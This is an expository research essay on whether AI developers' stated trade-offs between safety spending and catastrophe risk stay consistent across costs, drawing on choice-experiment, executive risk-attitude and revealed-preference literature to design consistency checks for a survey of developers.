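In a choice experiment, respondents see many costs, and the researcher decides which ones. Someone with stable preferences would simply reject more programmes if the costs were higher, and the researcher would estimate the same willingness to pay. To test this, a researcher can give two groups the same choices with different costs. Glenk, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting cost vector effects in discrete choice experiments*, found only seven studies that had done so. One of them also switched between real and hypothetical payments, so it can't isolate the effect of costs. The other six gave mixed results:

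| What people chose between | Change in the costs shown | Effect on willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supplies with fewer power cuts | 200 Swedish kronor added to every cost | Significantly higher |
| Versions of a consumer good | Highest price raised by half | Up to 68% higher |
| Types of rice, with real purchases | All prices doubled | Significantly higher |
| Ways to improve river health | Costs tripled | Higher, but not significantly |
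| Plans for managing a river catchment | Most costs raised by about half or more | Significantly higher for one feature only |
| Cervical cancer screening | Higher costs, along with changes to other features | Different for most single features, but not for whole packages |

Not all the studies that found little effect are reassuring. In the river health study, the low costs reduced the estimated benefits by 45%. A difference that large could reverse a decision about whether to fund a project, even if it isn't statistically significant. In the catchment study, both groups accepted the cheapest, middle and most expensive options at about the same rates, although the actual costs differed between the groups. People seem to have judged each cost by how it ranked among the others.

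Glenk and colleagues tested this with 1,795 people in Scotland, who chose between plans to restore peatland. The lowest cost was always £10 a year, and the highest was £150, £250 or £400, depending on the group. The highest cost affected how many people used simple rules, such as always picking the cheapest plan. After Glenk and colleagues adjusted for one such rule, willingness to pay was higher in the groups that saw higher costs.

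A respondent who judges each cost by its rank among the costs listed is hard to detect with a single questionnaire. Suppose an engineer wants 0.1 points of risk reduction for the lowest cost she sees, 0.5 for the middle one and 1.0 for the highest. Her threshold for a cost of 5% of budget is then 0.5 points if the survey lists 1%, 5% and 20%, but 1.0 if it lists 1%, 2% and 5%. Budget limits, fixed costs and rival developers can't explain the change, because none of them depends on which other costs appear in a survey.

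The best rational explanation is again that respondents learn something from the costs. Glenk and colleagues cite experiments by Sugden and others in which anchors had an effect only when they were plausible prices for something the person might buy. This would make sense if people read "would you pay £50?" as a hint that £50 is a normal price. A cost of 20% of budget might influence an executive who considers it possible more than one who finds it absurd.

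### Judging by proportions

Many people judge a benefit by the share of a problem that it solves. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked respondents for a trade-off threshold, the number of lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. Respondents would therefore have spent $10 million to save 9,000 people in the smaller group but not to save 50,000 in the larger one.

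The results of the airbag survey are close to what this habit would produce. The first airbag lowers a risk from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, a 40% reduction, and the second lowers it from 2.0 to 1.5, a 25% reduction. Someone who looks only at these percentages would pay 1.6 times as much for the first airbag, and respondents as a whole would pay 1.48 times as much. Respondents may therefore seem insensitive to the size of the reduction partly because they judged it by percentage when they should have used the absolute change. The survey can't settle this, and the respondents who saw the dots came closer to the factor of two that the absolute reductions call for.

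A benefit can seem larger when it is described as a number of deaths avoided than as the equivalent change in risk. Kjær and Nielsen (2016) gave three groups the same choices between public safety programmes but described the benefit in different but equivalent ways. Preferences for the programmes were much stronger when the descriptions mentioned avoided deaths, particularly among people who were less comfortable with numbers.

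If an AI developer judged risk reductions by proportion, the threshold would depend strongly on the baseline risk. An engineer might want a tenth of the risk removed for 1% of budget, a quarter for 5% and half for 20%. With a baseline of 3%, her thresholds are 0.3, 0.75 and 1.5 percentage points. With a baseline of 30%, they are 3, 7.5 and 15 points. At the higher baseline she would turn down a measure that costs 1% of budget and removes two points of catastrophe risk, although at the lower one she would pay 20% of budget to remove 1.5 points.

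The dead-anyway effect described earlier works in the opposite direction, and should lower a developer's thresholds by at most roughly a quarter when the baseline rises from 3% to 30%. If a developer demands more risk reduction at the higher baseline, that is therefore a fairly clear sign of proportional thinking, unless the developer assumes that a larger risk offers cheaper ways to reduce it elsewhere and is saving money for them.

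Even at a single baseline, the engineer's three thresholds are too close together. Her thresholds are shares of the risk, so they can't exceed the whole risk. She starts at a tenth of it, so her threshold can rise at most tenfold, while a log developer's rises 22-fold between the lowest and highest costs.

People can apply the same thinking to the cost. Going from 1% of budget to 2% feels like a large increase because it doubles the cost, while going from 20% to 21% feels negligible. If each doubling of the cost adds 0.05 points to a respondent's threshold, the answers are 0.10, 0.22 and 0.32, fairly close to the second respondent's. But for a real company, going from 20% to 21% should do at least as much harm as going from 1% to 2%.

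### Answering by a fixed rule

Some respondents don't weigh cost against benefit. They may reject everything above a round number, accept anything that improves safety, or refuse to pay on principle. All three patterns appear in surveys of the public. Krupnick and colleagues report that a considerable share of respondents typically put the value of a lower risk of death at zero. In the data sets that Whitehead and colleagues reanalysed, an average of 23% of respondents still said yes at or near the highest price.

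Glenk and colleagues describe people in choice experiments who always pick the most expensive option, perhaps because they assume it must be the best or hope to push policymakers into acting. Others rule out any option above a certain cost and take the cheapest of the rest, which lets them show support for a cause without considering how much each plan would achieve. In two environmental surveys the paper cites, 22% and 31% of respondents said they had ignored the cost. Statistical estimates of this share run as high as 90%, but they may include people who care a little about cost.

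The rules produce very different thresholds:

| Rule | 1% of budget | 5% of budget | 20% of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never spend more than 10% | 0.10 points | 0.51 points | Refuses any reduction |
| Accept anything that improves safety | Smallest reduction offered | Smallest reduction offered | Smallest reduction offered |
| Ignore the cost until it is alarming | 0.10 points | 0.10 points | 2.2 points |
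| Never pay for safety | Refuses any reduction | Refuses any reduction | Refuses any reduction |

A company may have a good reason for a limit of 10%, such as long contracts that tie up the rest of its budget. The limit is probably arbitrary if it stays at the same round number when circumstances change. A developer with a real constraint should accept more than 10% if it can spread the cost over three years, while a developer using a rule of thumb may still refuse. Similarly, the threshold could jump at 20% because the respondent has only just started to consider the cost, or because the company would lose its lead over a rival at that point.

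A developer who accepts every offer can also be consistent. One who considers catastrophe 100 times worse than the log developer does would have thresholds of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.022 points. If the smallest reduction in the survey is 0.1 points, this developer accepts every offer, giving the same answers as someone following a slogan.

Even a few people who answer by a rule can distort a group's average. Suppose 80 of 100 employees would pay 3% of budget for a testing programme, and the other 20 say yes to the highest cost on the form, whatever it is. If that cost is 8%, the average is 4.0% of budget. If it is 20%, the average rises to 6.4%, although nobody's view of the programme has changed. The median is 3% in both cases. Glenk and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how higher costs in a survey can raise estimates of willingness to pay without any anchoring.

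### Would AI developers answer in the same way?

All of this evidence comes from members of the public and students, so applying it to AI developers is an inference. People who bought an imaginary airbag were spending their own money on their own survival, whereas an engineer at an AI company would be spending the company's money on a risk that falls mostly on other people.

Of these problems, confusion about small numbers is probably the least likely to affect AI developers. In Hammitt and Graham's survey, 32% of respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. Few machine learning engineers would make that mistake, and Kjær and Nielsen's results suggest that people who are good with numbers are less affected by how a survey presents the risk. But people can understand the numbers and still not know what a reduction in risk is worth to them. Ariely and colleagues found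 their anchoring effects among MIT undergraduates, business students and a few recruiters from investment banks.

Developers should be harder to anchor where they have experience. Glenk and colleagues expect this of people who know a good well, and they cite a field experiment in support. But participants who heard the same noise repeatedly stayed anchored to their first number. AI developers know a great deal about what computing power and delays cost them, but they have almost no experience of buying a half-percentage-point reduction in catastrophe risk, and they rarely find out afterwards whether a purchase was worth it.

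AI developers also come to a survey with numbers already in mind. OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute, others have called for a third of research budgets, and the AI Futures Project suggested a minimum of 25%. These are all plausible figures for safety spending, and plausible figures anchor people's answers most strongly. An engineer who remembers the 20% pledge may find a 5% cost modest, while one who has just argued with a manager over 1% may find it enormous, even if the two agree about the danger.

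In the noise experiments, the anchors changed the prices people asked for but not how they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Developers might similarly agree on which safety measures are worth more than others while giving arbitrary prices for all of them.

Finally, a survey of developers would be small, and a small group can look inconsistent even if every person in it is consistent. The data sets reanalysed by Whitehead and colleagues had an average of 71 people at each price, yet in 22% of comparisons between one price and the next higher price, the share who said yes did not fall as it should. With only ten developers at each cost, a researcher should expect such reversals quite often, whatever the developers' preferences.

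## Do company decision-makers keep the same trade-off when the stakes grow?

Executives who invest a company's money resemble AI developers more closely than people buying an imaginary airbag do. They spend an employer's budget, compare projects of very different sizes, and answer to colleagues who may disagree. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked them how much risk they would take on the company's behalf. Most of the questions concern ordinary investments, in which a company risks money to make money, so applying the answers to safety requires a further inference.

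### Thirty-six executives at one company

In 1966, Ralph Swalm published a study of about 100 executives. He used their choices between risky and certain investments to draw a curve for each person showing how much different gains and losses mattered to them. *Why Are Large Company Leaders So Risk Averse?* (Low, 2020) reposts an article by Dan Lovallo, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues that describes the results. The executives turned down risks that looked attractive for their companies, and some admitted that their caution was bad for the company but good for their careers.

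Swalm treated values from a person's early answers as exact and used them to interpret later answers, so one early mistake could distort a whole curve. Carl Spetzler tried to avoid this in a 1968 study, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). He interviewed 36 people at one industrial company with sales of about $2 billion and an investment budget of about $90 million a year. They included the president, the vice presidents and 15 line managers.

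Each person considered 40 hypothetical investments, half costing $3 million and half $50 million. Spetzler asked what they would recommend as company policy, not what they usually did. One $3 million investment would either gain the company $5 million or lose it $3 million, after allowing for the timing of the payments. He asked whether they would recommend it with a 75% chance of success, then lowered the chance until they were about to refuse. To illustrate the odds, he showed them a disc that was part green and part red and asked them to imagine throwing a dart at it while it spun.

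This investment breaks even on average at a 37.5% chance of success, so an executive who insists on 50% demands an extra 12.5 percentage points, which Spetzler called the *probability premium*. Nobody accepted less than the break-even chance. The premium generally rose with the sums at stake, but it rose strongly only among the $50 million investments. This makes sense for a company that could afford fewer than two such investments a year.

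The executives disagreed most when the stakes were highest, even though they had worked together for years. Depending on the investment, their premiums differed from the group average by 8 to 12 points on the $3 million investments and by 12 to 17 points on the $50 million ones. One of the large investments would gain $30 million or lose $25 million, so it broke even at about a 45% chance of success, but at least one executive wanted 95%. Executives at an AI company might similarly agree about an extra week of testing but disagree widely about a six-month delay.

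Their answers also depended on what they had just been asked. After considering a large investment, many became less cautious about small ones. The range of costs in a survey can similarly change how the public answers.

To turn these answers into a company policy, Spetzler looked for a formula that could fit each person's general pattern. He adjusted people's answers to fit different formulas, showed them the results, and settled on a form whose adjusted answers they preferred to their own. He then interviewed the top policymakers again and used the results to start two negotiating sessions, where they agreed on a policy for trial use. He had criticised an earlier study for averaging executives' answers, which ignores differences in authority and assumes that people would compromise at exactly the average. A company's willingness to pay may also not exist until its leaders have negotiated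 it.

### Risk tolerance as a single number

A company can summarise such a policy in one number, its *risk tolerance*. Ronald Howard derives the formula behind it from a simple condition. Suppose you would exchange a gamble for a certain $25, and somebody then adds $100 to every possible outcome. If you would now exchange it for exactly $125, and you reason this way about every gamble, your utility function must be either a straight line or an exponential curve. For a cautious company, it can take this form:

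*u*(*x*) = −*e*^(−*x*/*ρ*)

Here *x* is the gain or loss and *ρ* is the risk tolerance in dollars. A company with a larger *ρ* is willing to take more risk. The condition also implies that a company's attitude to a given gamble stays the same as it gets richer, so a fast-growing company would have to revise *ρ* from time to time.

Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988) relates a company's risk tolerance to its financial size. His best-known rule of thumb sets risk tolerance at about a sixth of shareholders' equity. *Corporate Risk Attitudes* describes another rule, from a study of oil exploration, that sets it at about a quarter of the exploration unit's annual budget.

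Take a company with $3 billion of equity and a risk tolerance of $500 million. It can invest $100 million in a project that will return either $400 million or nothing, so it stands to gain $300 million or lose $100 million. If *q* is the chance of loss, the company should invest as long as:

*q* · *e*^(100/500) + (1 − *q*) · *e*^(−300/500) ≤ 1

The highest acceptable chance of loss is 67%. For a project a tenth of the size, it rises to 74%, just below the 75% at which the project breaks even on average. A company with one stable attitude to risk should therefore be less cautious about the smaller project.

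The same number can be applied to safety costs. Suppose a developer has a risk tolerance of a quarter of its budget and would accept a cost of 1% of budget to remove 0.10 points of catastrophe risk. With exponential utility, it should require a reduction of 0.54 points to accept a cost of 5%, and 3.0 points to accept 20%. For the 20% cost, the log developer from earlier would require 2.2 points and the inconsistent second respondent only 0.4. Financial caution therefore widens the gap between that respondent's answer and a consistent one.

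### The same answer for $10 million and $100 million

Koller, Lovallo and Williams (*A bias against investment?*, 2011) asked executives about the two investments in this example. More than 1,500 people from 90 countries answered the survey in February 2011, and nearly two-thirds worked at companies with revenues above $1 billion. Most would accept at most a 1% to 20% chance of losing the $100 million, and they were just as cautious about the $10 million. Lovallo and colleagues give the average limits as 18% for the large investment and 19% for the small one. In both cases, only 9% would accept a 40% or higher chance of loss.

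No single risk tolerance produces both averages:

| Risk tolerance | Highest acceptable chance of losing $100 million | Highest acceptable chance of losing $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 67% | 74% |
| $58 million | 18% | 68% |
| $6 million | About 1 in 17 million | 19% |
| Survey average | 18% | 19% |

An executive cautious enough to stop at 19% for the small investment should reject the large one at practically any risk.

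Caution about small investments is also expensive for a large company. Suppose it has ten unrelated $10 million projects, each with a 30% chance of returning nothing and a 70% chance of returning $40 million. The average respondent would reject all ten. Yet together they cost $100 million, the same as the large investment, and the chance that the company loses money overall is below 0.2%.

The answers may be defensible. The question didn't fix the size of the company, so people may have imagined a smaller business when they considered the smaller sum. They may also distrust forecasts. At one company that Lovallo and colleagues advised, the official risk analysis put the chance of losing money at zero for every project. Somebody used to such analyses might leave a wide safety margin whatever the size of the investment. The averages could also match without each person giving the same answer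 twice, because some people could have become more cautious and others less.

Lovallo and colleagues favour the explanation that Swalm's executives gave, which is that a manager with only a few projects can lose their reputation over a failure the company would hardly notice. The economist Richard Thaler asked 22 heads of magazines at one publisher whether they would accept an even chance of making the parent company $2 million or losing it $1 million. Only three said yes, but the CEO wanted all 22 to accept. If they had, the company could have expected to gain $11 million, with about a 7% chance of losing money overall if the outcomes were independent. The managers' answers may be consistent with protecting their careers but still be a poor guide to what the company should do.

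### When every option is a loss

Executives who are this cautious about investments may still not spend heavily on safety. A safety measure usually replaces a chance of a larger loss with a sure cost, and people often prefer to gamble in that situation. Wehrung's *Risk taking over gains and losses* cites several studies in which experienced executives took risks to avoid losses that wouldn't ruin the company. An analysis of executives' utility curves, including some of Swalm's, found the same tendency.

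Suppose a cyberattack would cost a developer $1 billion, and a testing programme would lower its probability from 3.0% to 2.5%. The expected saving is $5 million. Under the exponential formula, a developer with a risk tolerance of $500 million should pay up to about $13.6 million for the programme. But an executive who would rather risk a large loss than accept a smaller certain one could refuse to pay even $5 million. The same person might therefore seem too cautious about new products but too willing to go without safeguards, so a researcher shouldn't use a company's investment record to predict what it would pay for safety.

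The payment also depends on the size of the loss. If the attack would cost only $100 million, the cautious developer should pay about $0.55 million for the same half point. Making the loss ten times larger multiplies the payment by about 25, because the larger loss is twice the company's risk tolerance. To be consistent, this developer must therefore pay more per point when the loss is larger.

### The price of a year of life

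Actual safety measures differ in cost per year of life saved far more than these calculations would justify. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected economic analyses of 587 measures in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000.

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
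|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |

At these medians, the money that saves one year of life through toxin control could save about 58 years through injury reduction. The list doesn't show how much any one organisation was willing to pay, because analysts can estimate the cost of a measure that everybody rejects. But some of the expensive measures were carried out. NCPA, an American think tank, cites radiation controls at phosphorus plants, which cost $2.8 million a year, or $5.4 million per year of life saved, and saved at most one life a decade.

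The usual objection to such differences is that they waste lives. In a preface to their papers on health and safety, Howard and Matheson note that a nuclear designer achieves the most safety by using the same value of life in every part of the design. If engineers buy safeguards at $5 million per life saved in one part of a plant but reject safeguards at $1 million per life in another, they could save more people by moving money from the first part to the second. An AI company makes the same mistake if it pays 8% of its budget per point to prevent cyberattacks but refuses to pay 2% per point to prevent an equally bad accident.

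### Paying more where the risk is higher

British safety law departs from a uniform price on purpose. Under the "reasonably practicable" rule described earlier, the owner of a hazardous site must compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", in the words of a judgment quoted by HSE, the British workplace safety regulator. Delay therefore counts as a cost. In UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views circulated among pipeline operators, the limit of "grossly disproportionate" cost becomes a formula:

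cost / benefit > disproportion factor

If the ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the factor, the measure isn't worth doing. HSE has no fixed method for setting the factor, but it should be higher where the risk is higher. Its nuclear specialists start with a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and, according to a copy of the guidance from UKOPA (2025), 2 for low risks to the public. An operator would then have to take a measure with benefits worth £1 million if it cost up to £2 million and the public risk was low, with a higher limit where the risk is high. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* explains that the operator can first subtract its own savings from the cost, such as lower equipment costs.

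This policy could save fewer lives than a uniform price, because the money spent at a high-risk site might remove more risk if it were spent elsewhere. The best argument for it is probably fairness, since nobody should have to live with an unusually high risk just because it is expensive to reduce.

A developer who followed such a rule might pay 8% of budget per point when the baseline risk is low and 12% when it is high. A researcher shouldn't call that inconsistent. But the factor depends on the risk, not on the cost of the measure, so the rule doesn't justify thresholds that hardly rise with that cost.

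### From ordinary companies to AI developers

AI companies have managers who answer for one project and executives who answer for all of them, so the gap Thaler found could well appear there too. Managers worried about their careers may even spend too little on safety. A team leader who delays a launch must explain the delay to colleagues, but can't point to a catastrophe it prevented.

The biggest difference is who bears the harm. Risk tolerance describes how a company treats its own money. If the cyberattack in the earlier example does $10 billion of damage and costs the developer $1 billion in fines and lost customers, the $13.6 million figure leaves out the other $9 billion. The British rule is a better model because it makes operators count the lives they save, even when saving them doesn't affect profits.

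The argument against caution also weakens as the stakes grow. Lovallo and colleagues want companies to be nearly neutral towards most risks because losses on separate projects average out and investors can spread their money over many companies. *Corporate Risk Attitudes* describes a similar approach, but only for "unsystematic" risks, which investors can diversify away. A permanent loss of human control over AI would hit every company at once and could happen only once, so gains on other projects or investments could not offset it.

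No one can show AI executives the correct probability as the red part of a disc, either. Spetzler warned that executives may reject the result of their own risk policy when they disagree with the probabilities used to calculate it. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* concludes that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates. If that holds for AI executives, they may respond as weakly as the public does to the size of a risk reduction.

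Competition also changes the alternatives. An executive in Spetzler's study could reject an investment and leave the company roughly where it was. For an AI developer with rivals close behind, delaying for a safety measure also risks a large loss, so a developer willing to gamble to avoid losses would no longer clearly prefer to skip the measure.

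## How can a survey test whether the trade-off holds across costs?

A single stated threshold can't show whether a developer weighed cost against risk, followed a fixed rule or started from an arbitrary number. To tell these apart, a researcher has to ask each developer about several costs and compare developers who saw different costs first. Surveys about the risk of death include most parts of such a test, but no one seems to have combined them for AI developers.

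### Setting up the questions

Only the cost should change from one question to the next, so the wording has to fix everything else that could reasonably affect the answer:

> Your company will soon release its most capable model. There is a 3.0% chance that within a year the model will enable a cyberattack that causes more than $10 billion in damage. A safety measure would lower that chance. It would cost 5% of this year's research budget, including everything needed to adopt it, and the company has approved no other new safety spending. Your competitors must adopt the same measure at the same time. What is the smallest reduction in the risk, in percentage points, for which you personally think the company should adopt the measure? Please assume the measure would achieve that reduction.

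Respondents who would refuse even if the measure removed all 3.0 points tick a separate box.

The details about set-up costs, other spending and competitors guard against the legitimate price changes discussed earlier. The question includes the words "you personally" because an engineer who gives her own view at 1% but predicts the board's decision at 20% may look inconsistent even though both answers are sincere. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) similarly suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role.

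The survey could ask about costs of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of budget. The researcher randomly assigns respondents to three groups, which see 1%, 5% or 20% first, and then shows everyone the other four costs in random order, one per page. Differences between the groups' first answers show how people respond to cost when no earlier cost question can influence them. The later answers show how each person adjusts as the cost changes.

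Asking respondents how sure they are after each answer also helps. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2024) reports 30 experiments on economic decisions. The researchers varied one quantity over several rounds and asked participants each time how likely they were to have missed the best decision. In 93% of the experiments, less certain people responded less to the change. If unsure developers' thresholds rise more slowly with cost than those of confident developers, the difficulty of the question is a more likely explanation than unusual preferences.

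### Checks on each person's answers

After a few unrelated questions, the respondent answers five more about safety measures. The table shows what the log developer from the earlier examples would say.

| Check | Question | Log developer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Thresholds at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of budget | 0.10, 0.20, 0.51, 1.05 and 2.2 points |
| Reverse | Highest acceptable cost for 0.51 points | 5% of budget |
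| Package | Threshold for another 15% of budget, after the company has spent 5% on a first measure | 1.7 points |
| Units | Threshold for a cost of "18 days of research spending" | About 0.5 points |
| Baseline | Threshold at 5% of budget if the baseline risk is 6.0% | About 0.5 points |
| Repeat | Threshold at 5% of budget again | About 0.5 points |

Thresholds should never fall as the cost rises. Someone who gave five different numbers in random order would pass this check only one time in 120, compared with one in six if the survey used three costs. But the second respondent, who wants 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points at costs of 1%, 5% and 20%, passes.

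The reverse question is a much stricter test of that respondent's answers. If the answers reflect real but unusual preferences, the same person should pay 1% of budget for a reduction of 0.1 points, 5% for 0.2 and 20% for 0.4. Each doubling of the risk reduction should raise the payment four- or fivefold. People in the airbag survey would pay only 48% more for a doubling, and a respondent who adjusted that little would offer 1%, 1.5% and 2.2%. Those payments would contradict the thresholds, so the reverse question can distinguish unusual preferences from a failure to adjust.

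For the package check, the researcher adds the thresholds for two measures and compares the sum with the threshold for both together. The log developer wants 0.51 points for the first 5% of budget and 1.71 for the next 15%, which add up to the 2.22 points it wants for 20%. The second respondent wants 0.2 points for 5% and 0.4 for 20%, so the further 15% should require only 0.2 points. Someone who ignores the first measure might instead give 0.35 points, the threshold that the other answers suggest for a cost of 15%. The sum would then be 0.55 points, more than the 0.4-point threshold for the package.

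The order of the questions can produce a similar gap. *Peeling back the onion* (Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo, 2017) asked 1,000 French adults what they would pay to avoid a deadly risk from pesticides in food, first for individual household members and then for the whole household. In one group of answers, people would pay 1.4 times as much to protect the household as to protect themselves. But people who lived alone were asked about themselves twice, and in the same group of answers they would pay 1.5 times as much the second time. A survey of developers needs a similar control group, which gets another ordinary question instead of the one about the package.

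Five percent of a year's budget is about 18 days of spending, so stating the cost in days instead of as a percentage shouldn't change the threshold. To test a change in the unit of risk, the researcher can ask a yes/no question about the same measure twice, describing it once as removing 0.5 percentage points of risk and once as lowering the risk from 30 to 25 in 1,000. A higher baseline risk should barely change the threshold either, but a respondent who judges by proportions will want twice as many points when the baseline doubles.

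All these comparisons need an allowance for noise, which is what the repeated question measures. For each of *n* people, let *d* be the difference between the natural logarithms of the two answers. The typical size of the noise in one answer, *s*, then follows from:

*s*² = Σ*d*² / (2*n*)

If *s* is 0.3, people's answers typically differ from their own threshold by about a third. Two answers from a consistent person can then easily differ by a factor of two, so a reverse answer of 3% or 10% where 5% would be correct is very weak evidence of inconsistency. If each of the other five checks wrongly fails one consistent person in twenty, almost a quarter of consistent people will fail at least one. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make the noise look too small, so it is better to ask the repeat question on another day.

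### A test with two yes/no questions

Respondents who find it hard to name a threshold can take a shorter test. *Valuing Mortality Risk in Kuwait* (Alolayan, Evans and Hammitt) introduced it, and *Valuing Mortality Risk in China* (Hammitt, Geng and colleagues, 2019) used it in interviews with 1,051 residents of Chengdu. Interviewers offered each person two treatments in random order. One lowered the risk of dying that year by 3 in 10,000 at some price, and the other lowered it by 5 in 10,000 at five-thirds of that price.

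A person who said yes to both or no to both passed. Accepting only the larger reduction is inconsistent, because it implies that willingness to pay rises faster than the benefit. Accepting only the smaller one can be consistent in theory, but only for a very narrow range of valuations. If the smaller reduction is worth exactly its price *P*, the larger one should be worth between 1.53*P* and 1.67*P*, and it costs 1.67*P*. Hammitt and colleagues therefore counted this pattern as a failure too.

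Interviewers also asked people who refused every price whether they would take the treatment for free. About half the sample turned down at least one free treatment and failed for that reason. Of the 551 who remained, 440 passed the test of proportionality. The test is lenient, though, because somebody who would pay the same amount for either treatment passes by saying yes to both if both prices are low enough.

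For AI developers, the pair could be a 0.25-point reduction in risk for 2% of budget and a 0.5-point reduction for 4%. The researcher would have to vary both costs from person to person, because if both were far below everyone's limit, everyone would accept both offers and the test would not detect inconsistent answers.

### The slope test

With thresholds at several costs, a researcher can measure how fast they rise. The usual tool is a regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithms:

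log(threshold) = *a* + *b* · log(cost) + error

The slope *b* is roughly the percentage by which the threshold rises when the cost rises by 1%. Between the lowest and highest costs, the natural logarithm of the second respondent's threshold rises by 1.39 and the natural logarithm of the cost rises by 3.00. The slope between those two points is 1.39/3.00, or about 0.46, and the regression on all three answers gives the same figure.

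| Respondent | Thresholds at 1%, 5% and 20% of budget | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Values every dollar equally | 0.10, 0.50, 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Log developer | 0.10, 0.51, 2.2 | 1.03 |
| Steeper utility curve | 0.10, 0.52, 2.5 | 1.07 |
| Log developer who silently adds 3% for set-up costs | 0.10, 0.20, 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Raises the threshold by 48% per doubling of cost | 0.10, 0.25, 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Judges by the share of the risk removed | 0.3, 0.75, 1.5 | 0.54 |
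| Second respondent | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.46 |

A developer who adds set-up costs to the stated cost is consistent but still has a slope well below 1. So the test works only if respondents believe the stated cost includes all their costs.

Refusals can also bias the slope if the researcher records them as exact answers. Suppose a consistent developer cares a tenth as much about the catastrophe and would want reductions of 1, 5.1 and 22 points. With a baseline of 3.0%, the risk can't fall by more than 3.0 points, so this developer has to refuse at the two higher costs. Recording each refusal as 3.0 points gives a slope of 0.38, lower than the second respondent's. The regression should instead treat a refusal as showing only that the threshold is above 3.0 points. Hammitt and colleagues took the equivalent approach with their yes/no answers, which give only upper or lower limits on what a person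 would pay.

Surveys that ask for payments reverse the regression, relating the logarithm of the payment to that of the risk reduction. In theory the slope is slightly below 1, because each extra dollar is harder to give up. For Chengdu, Hammitt and colleagues put the acceptable range at 0.83 to 1. Using only the first risk reduction each person valued, they found a slope of 0.44 in the full sample and 0.75 among the 440 people who passed both tests.

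A *95% confidence interval* shows how precise such a slope is. If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true slope. For the 440 people in Chengdu, the interval runs from about 0.19 to 1.32, so Hammitt and colleagues can't rule out either payments proportional to risk or very weak sensitivity to it. The interval is wide partly because the two risk reductions differed by a factor of only 1.67. With the same number of people and equally varied answers, costs ranging from 1% to 20% of budget would make it about a fifth as wide.

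The precision of one person's estimated slope depends mostly on how many costs the survey asks about. The second respondent's three answers lie almost exactly on a line, so the interval for the slope runs from 0.21 to 0.71 and excludes 1. If the middle answer were 0.3 points instead of 0.2, the slope would still be about 0.47, but the interval would run from −1.3 to 2.2. The interval is so sensitive because fitting a line to three answers leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the noise. If answers miss the line by about a third, the typical interval is the slope plus or minus 1.8 with three costs, and plus or minus 0.4 with the five costs suggested here. Five costs would usually be enough to tell the second respondent from the log developer.

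The researcher should run the regression twice, once on each person's full set of answers and once on everyone's first answers. In the earlier example, each engineer answers 0.10 points for whatever cost comes first and then scales that answer correctly for the other costs. Each engineer's own answers have a slope of 1.03, but the slope across their first answers is zero.

### When a group passes and its members don't

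A group's slope can be close to 1 even when few of its members adjust properly, because people who respond too little offset those who respond too much. The French pesticide survey shows how this can mislead. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo ran a single regression on each person's first answer and the final one about the household, and found a slope of 0.69, not significantly different from 1. Payments didn't vary significantly with the baseline risk either, so the survey as a whole seemed to pass.

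They then used *latent class analysis*, a method that looks for groups of answers with different patterns when nobody knows in advance who belongs to which group. It found three:

| Share of responses | Slope | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.13 | Payments fall as the baseline risk rises |
| 42% | 0.74 | Passes the main tests |
| 29% | 1.56 | Predicted payment of over €200,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 |

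The weighted average of these slopes is 0.80, again not significantly different from 1. But 58% of the responses come from groups that fail the checks, either because people ignored the size of the risk reduction or because they offered far more than they earn. A survey of AI developers should therefore report how many people pass each check and plot every person's thresholds before reporting an average.

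### Afriat's efficiency index

The slope test assumes that a consistent threshold rises roughly in proportion to cost. Economists also have a test that assumes almost nothing about what people want. It uses *revealed preference*, the idea that someone who picks one option when they could have afforded another likes the first at least as much as the second.

Suppose a safety team has $10 million a quarter to divide between model tests and security audits, and prices change between quarters. The numbers are scaled up from an example in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021).

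| | Price of a test | Price of an audit | The team buys | Cost of the other quarter's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $0.5 million | $1 million | 4 tests and 8 audits | $5 million |
| Second quarter | $1 million | $0.5 million | 10 tests | $8 million |

In the first quarter, the team could have bought ten tests for half its money but chose the mixture. In the second, it could have bought the mixture and had $2 million left, but it chose the ten tests. No stable ranking of the two purchases explains both decisions. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, shows that a set of choices fits some utility function exactly when it contains no contradiction of this kind, including contradictions that span more than two choices. Economists call this condition the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*.

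Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. The researcher compares each purchase with the alternatives as if the team had only a fraction *e* of its money. At *e* = 0.9, the team could still afford the mixture in the second quarter, because it costs $8 million and the reduced budget is $9 million. Just below *e* = 0.8, the team could no longer afford it, and the contradiction disappears. The index is the cutoff below which no contradictions remain, here 0.8. Fully consistent choices score 1.

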